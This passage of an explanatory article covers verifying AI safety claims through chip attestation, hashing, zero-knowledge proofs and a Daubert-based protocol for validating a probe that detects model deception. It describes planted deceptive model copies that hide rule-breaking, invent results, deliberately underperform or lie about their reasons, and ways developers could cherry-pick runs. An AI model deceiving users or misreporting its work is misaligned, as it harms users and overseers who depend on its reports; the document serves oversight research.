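The chip first calculates a hash of the program and the model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one of the model's numbers changes. The chip then signs a record of the hashes, a process called attestation. If the program also records hashes of the transcripts and results, an auditor can check that the approved tool analysed the right model and that nobody edited the output.

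Lawfare describes an experiment in which two parties used this kind of technology without revealing their data to each other. According to Lawfare, recent Nvidia chips support the commercial version, called confidential computing, which is "probably enough to get us started with verification".

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a system for safety reports in the August 2026 post *Safety cases we can check together*. Tang's starting point is that users can't tell whether the model they use today is the one described in a system card, or whether the published transcripts are complete. The proposal has three steps:

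1. The developer includes a hash of each deployed version in the model's name, and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. Secure hardware keeps an unalterable record of the tests behind the system card, including complete transcripts.
3. A third party holds the exact model and releases it at an agreed point, such as when public models are already more dangerous on every tracked risk. Anyone can then repeat the tests.

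Tang's proposal covers the model and its tests. Adding a hash of the interpretability tool would extend the proposal to white-box findings. The first step is difficult because AI services process many users' requests together, and small rounding differences can change the output. The third step would discourage false reports, but the release would come too late to help a regulator decide whether to approve the model.

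Attestation also can't show that a tool is accurate, since readings from a useless probe can be signed too. A record of one run doesn't show how many others the developer discarded. To prevent this selection, the hardware would have to log every run of the tool on that model, and the developer would have to be unable to run a copy elsewhere. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way to break its protection.

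### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a mathematical statement without revealing the secret numbers in it. Tang suggests using such proofs in the third step, before the model's release. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The developer can then prove that the model with those weights produced a particular output. In principle, it could also prove that a secret probe gave a particular score for that run.

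Unlike attestation, this doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer. It proves that the developer did the calculation correctly but, like attestation, not that the score means anything. It also doesn't cover transcripts the developer left out.

The proofs take a lot of computation. Tang doesn't say how much, but zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At 15 minutes each, proving 3,000 runs one after another would take about a month. Newer systems may be faster, but frontier models are also much larger.

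Proving that a probe ran correctly takes little computation because the probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation. Most of the computation goes into proving that the model produced that activation. If the probe reads a layer halfway through the model, the developer can stop the proof there and avoid about half the computation. For now, a sensible compromise would be to use secure hardware for every run and zero-knowledge proofs for a few runs that the auditor picks afterwards.

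### A test for a deception probe

Suppose a vendor offers a probe as proof that a developer's new model does not deceive. The five Daubert factors (testing, peer review, error rate, standards and acceptance) can form the basis of a protocol for validating the probe.

The first step is to narrow the claim, since no test could cover every kind of deception in every situation. A testable version might be that, in at most one in 200 responses during coding work, the model knowingly gives users false information about what it did. The protocol would then test for four types of deception: hiding that it broke a rule, inventing results, deliberately underperforming, and lying about its reasons.

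An independent tester, paid from a common fund, trains the test models on the developer's premises. There are 120 copies of the developer's model, 30 for each of four types of deception, and each copy has a different planted deception. To check whether a copy is lying or mistaken, the tester asks for the same information in a neutral setting. A copy that answers correctly there but falsely in the test probably knows the truth.

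The tester also needs 120 honest copies. Half of them learn harmless habits through the same amount of extra training. Without that half, the probe could score well just by detecting that somebody had altered the model. The other half often make honest mistakes or write fiction about liars, which a poor probe might confuse with deception.

By the rule of three, even with a perfect score, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10% for each type, and the false alarm rate as high as about 2.5%. If the regulator wants stronger evidence, it has to pay for more copies.

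#### What to fix in advance

Before the test, the vendor gives the regulator a hash of the probe and fixes the layer it reads, its threshold and the rule for flagging a whole model. The tester fixes the pass mark and the number of responses to analyse. Responses that the probe can't process count against it, as in the strictest version of PathAI's analysis.

The rule for flagging a model matters a lot. Suppose the probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In 2,000 responses from an honest model, it will raise about 20 false alarms. If the rule flags only models with more than 30 alarms, about 1% of honest models will fail. But a model that deceives users in 10 of the 2,000 responses will average

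10 × 0.95 + 1,990 × 0.01 ≈ 29.4 alarms

and the rule will clear it about 60% of the time. That model deceives at exactly the rate in the claim, one response in 200, so this probe can't support the claim even though its error rates look excellent. A person could review each flag, but then the tester has to validate the probe and the reviewer together, as the FDA did with AIM-NASH and its pathologists.

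A test using only models that deceive often would make the probe look far better than it is, so the planted models should deceive at different rates, including rates close to the limit stated in the claim.

#### What to report

The public report should give the number of hits and misses for each type and rate of deception, the false alarms for each kind of honest copy, and every abandoned or repeated run. It should also compare the probe with a capable AI model that reads only the transcripts.

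The regulator should receive the full records. The vendor may comment on the report and ask the tester to remove trade secrets, but it shouldn't be able to remove a result.

For peer review, outside scientists should criticise the protocol before the test starts. The vendor could also train a probe the same way on Olmo, a model reviewers can inspect, so that they can rerun the whole analysis. Standards would specify who may run the probe and with which settings. In every later audit, the tester could slip in a few new deceptive copies to check that the probe still works.

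General acceptance should count least, because few people work in this field and many of them work for developers or vendors. Acceptance would mean more if several independent teams had built similar probes and found that they performed equally well.

#### When to test again

The regulator could set the amount of retesting by the size of the change:

| Change | New test |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes only the threshold | Recalculate the results from saved scores, then confirm them on a few new copies |
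| The vendor retrains the probe | Full test with new planted deceptions |
| The developer gives the same model some further training | Short test with ten new deceptive copies of each type; full test if the probe does worse |
| The developer releases a new base model | Full test |
| The developer wants to use the probe for a new purpose, such as medical advice | Full test for that purpose |

A short test supports only a weaker claim. If the probe catches all ten deceptive copies of a type, its true miss rate could still be about 26%. The regulator could accept a short test for a few months while the tester prepares a full one, but give a clean result less weight.

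The tester should compare each version with the last fully tested version, not the one just before it, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed. If each of five updates raised the share of deceptive copies the probe misses by 2 percentage points, each update would look harmless, but the total increase of 10 points could be enough to fail the original pass mark.
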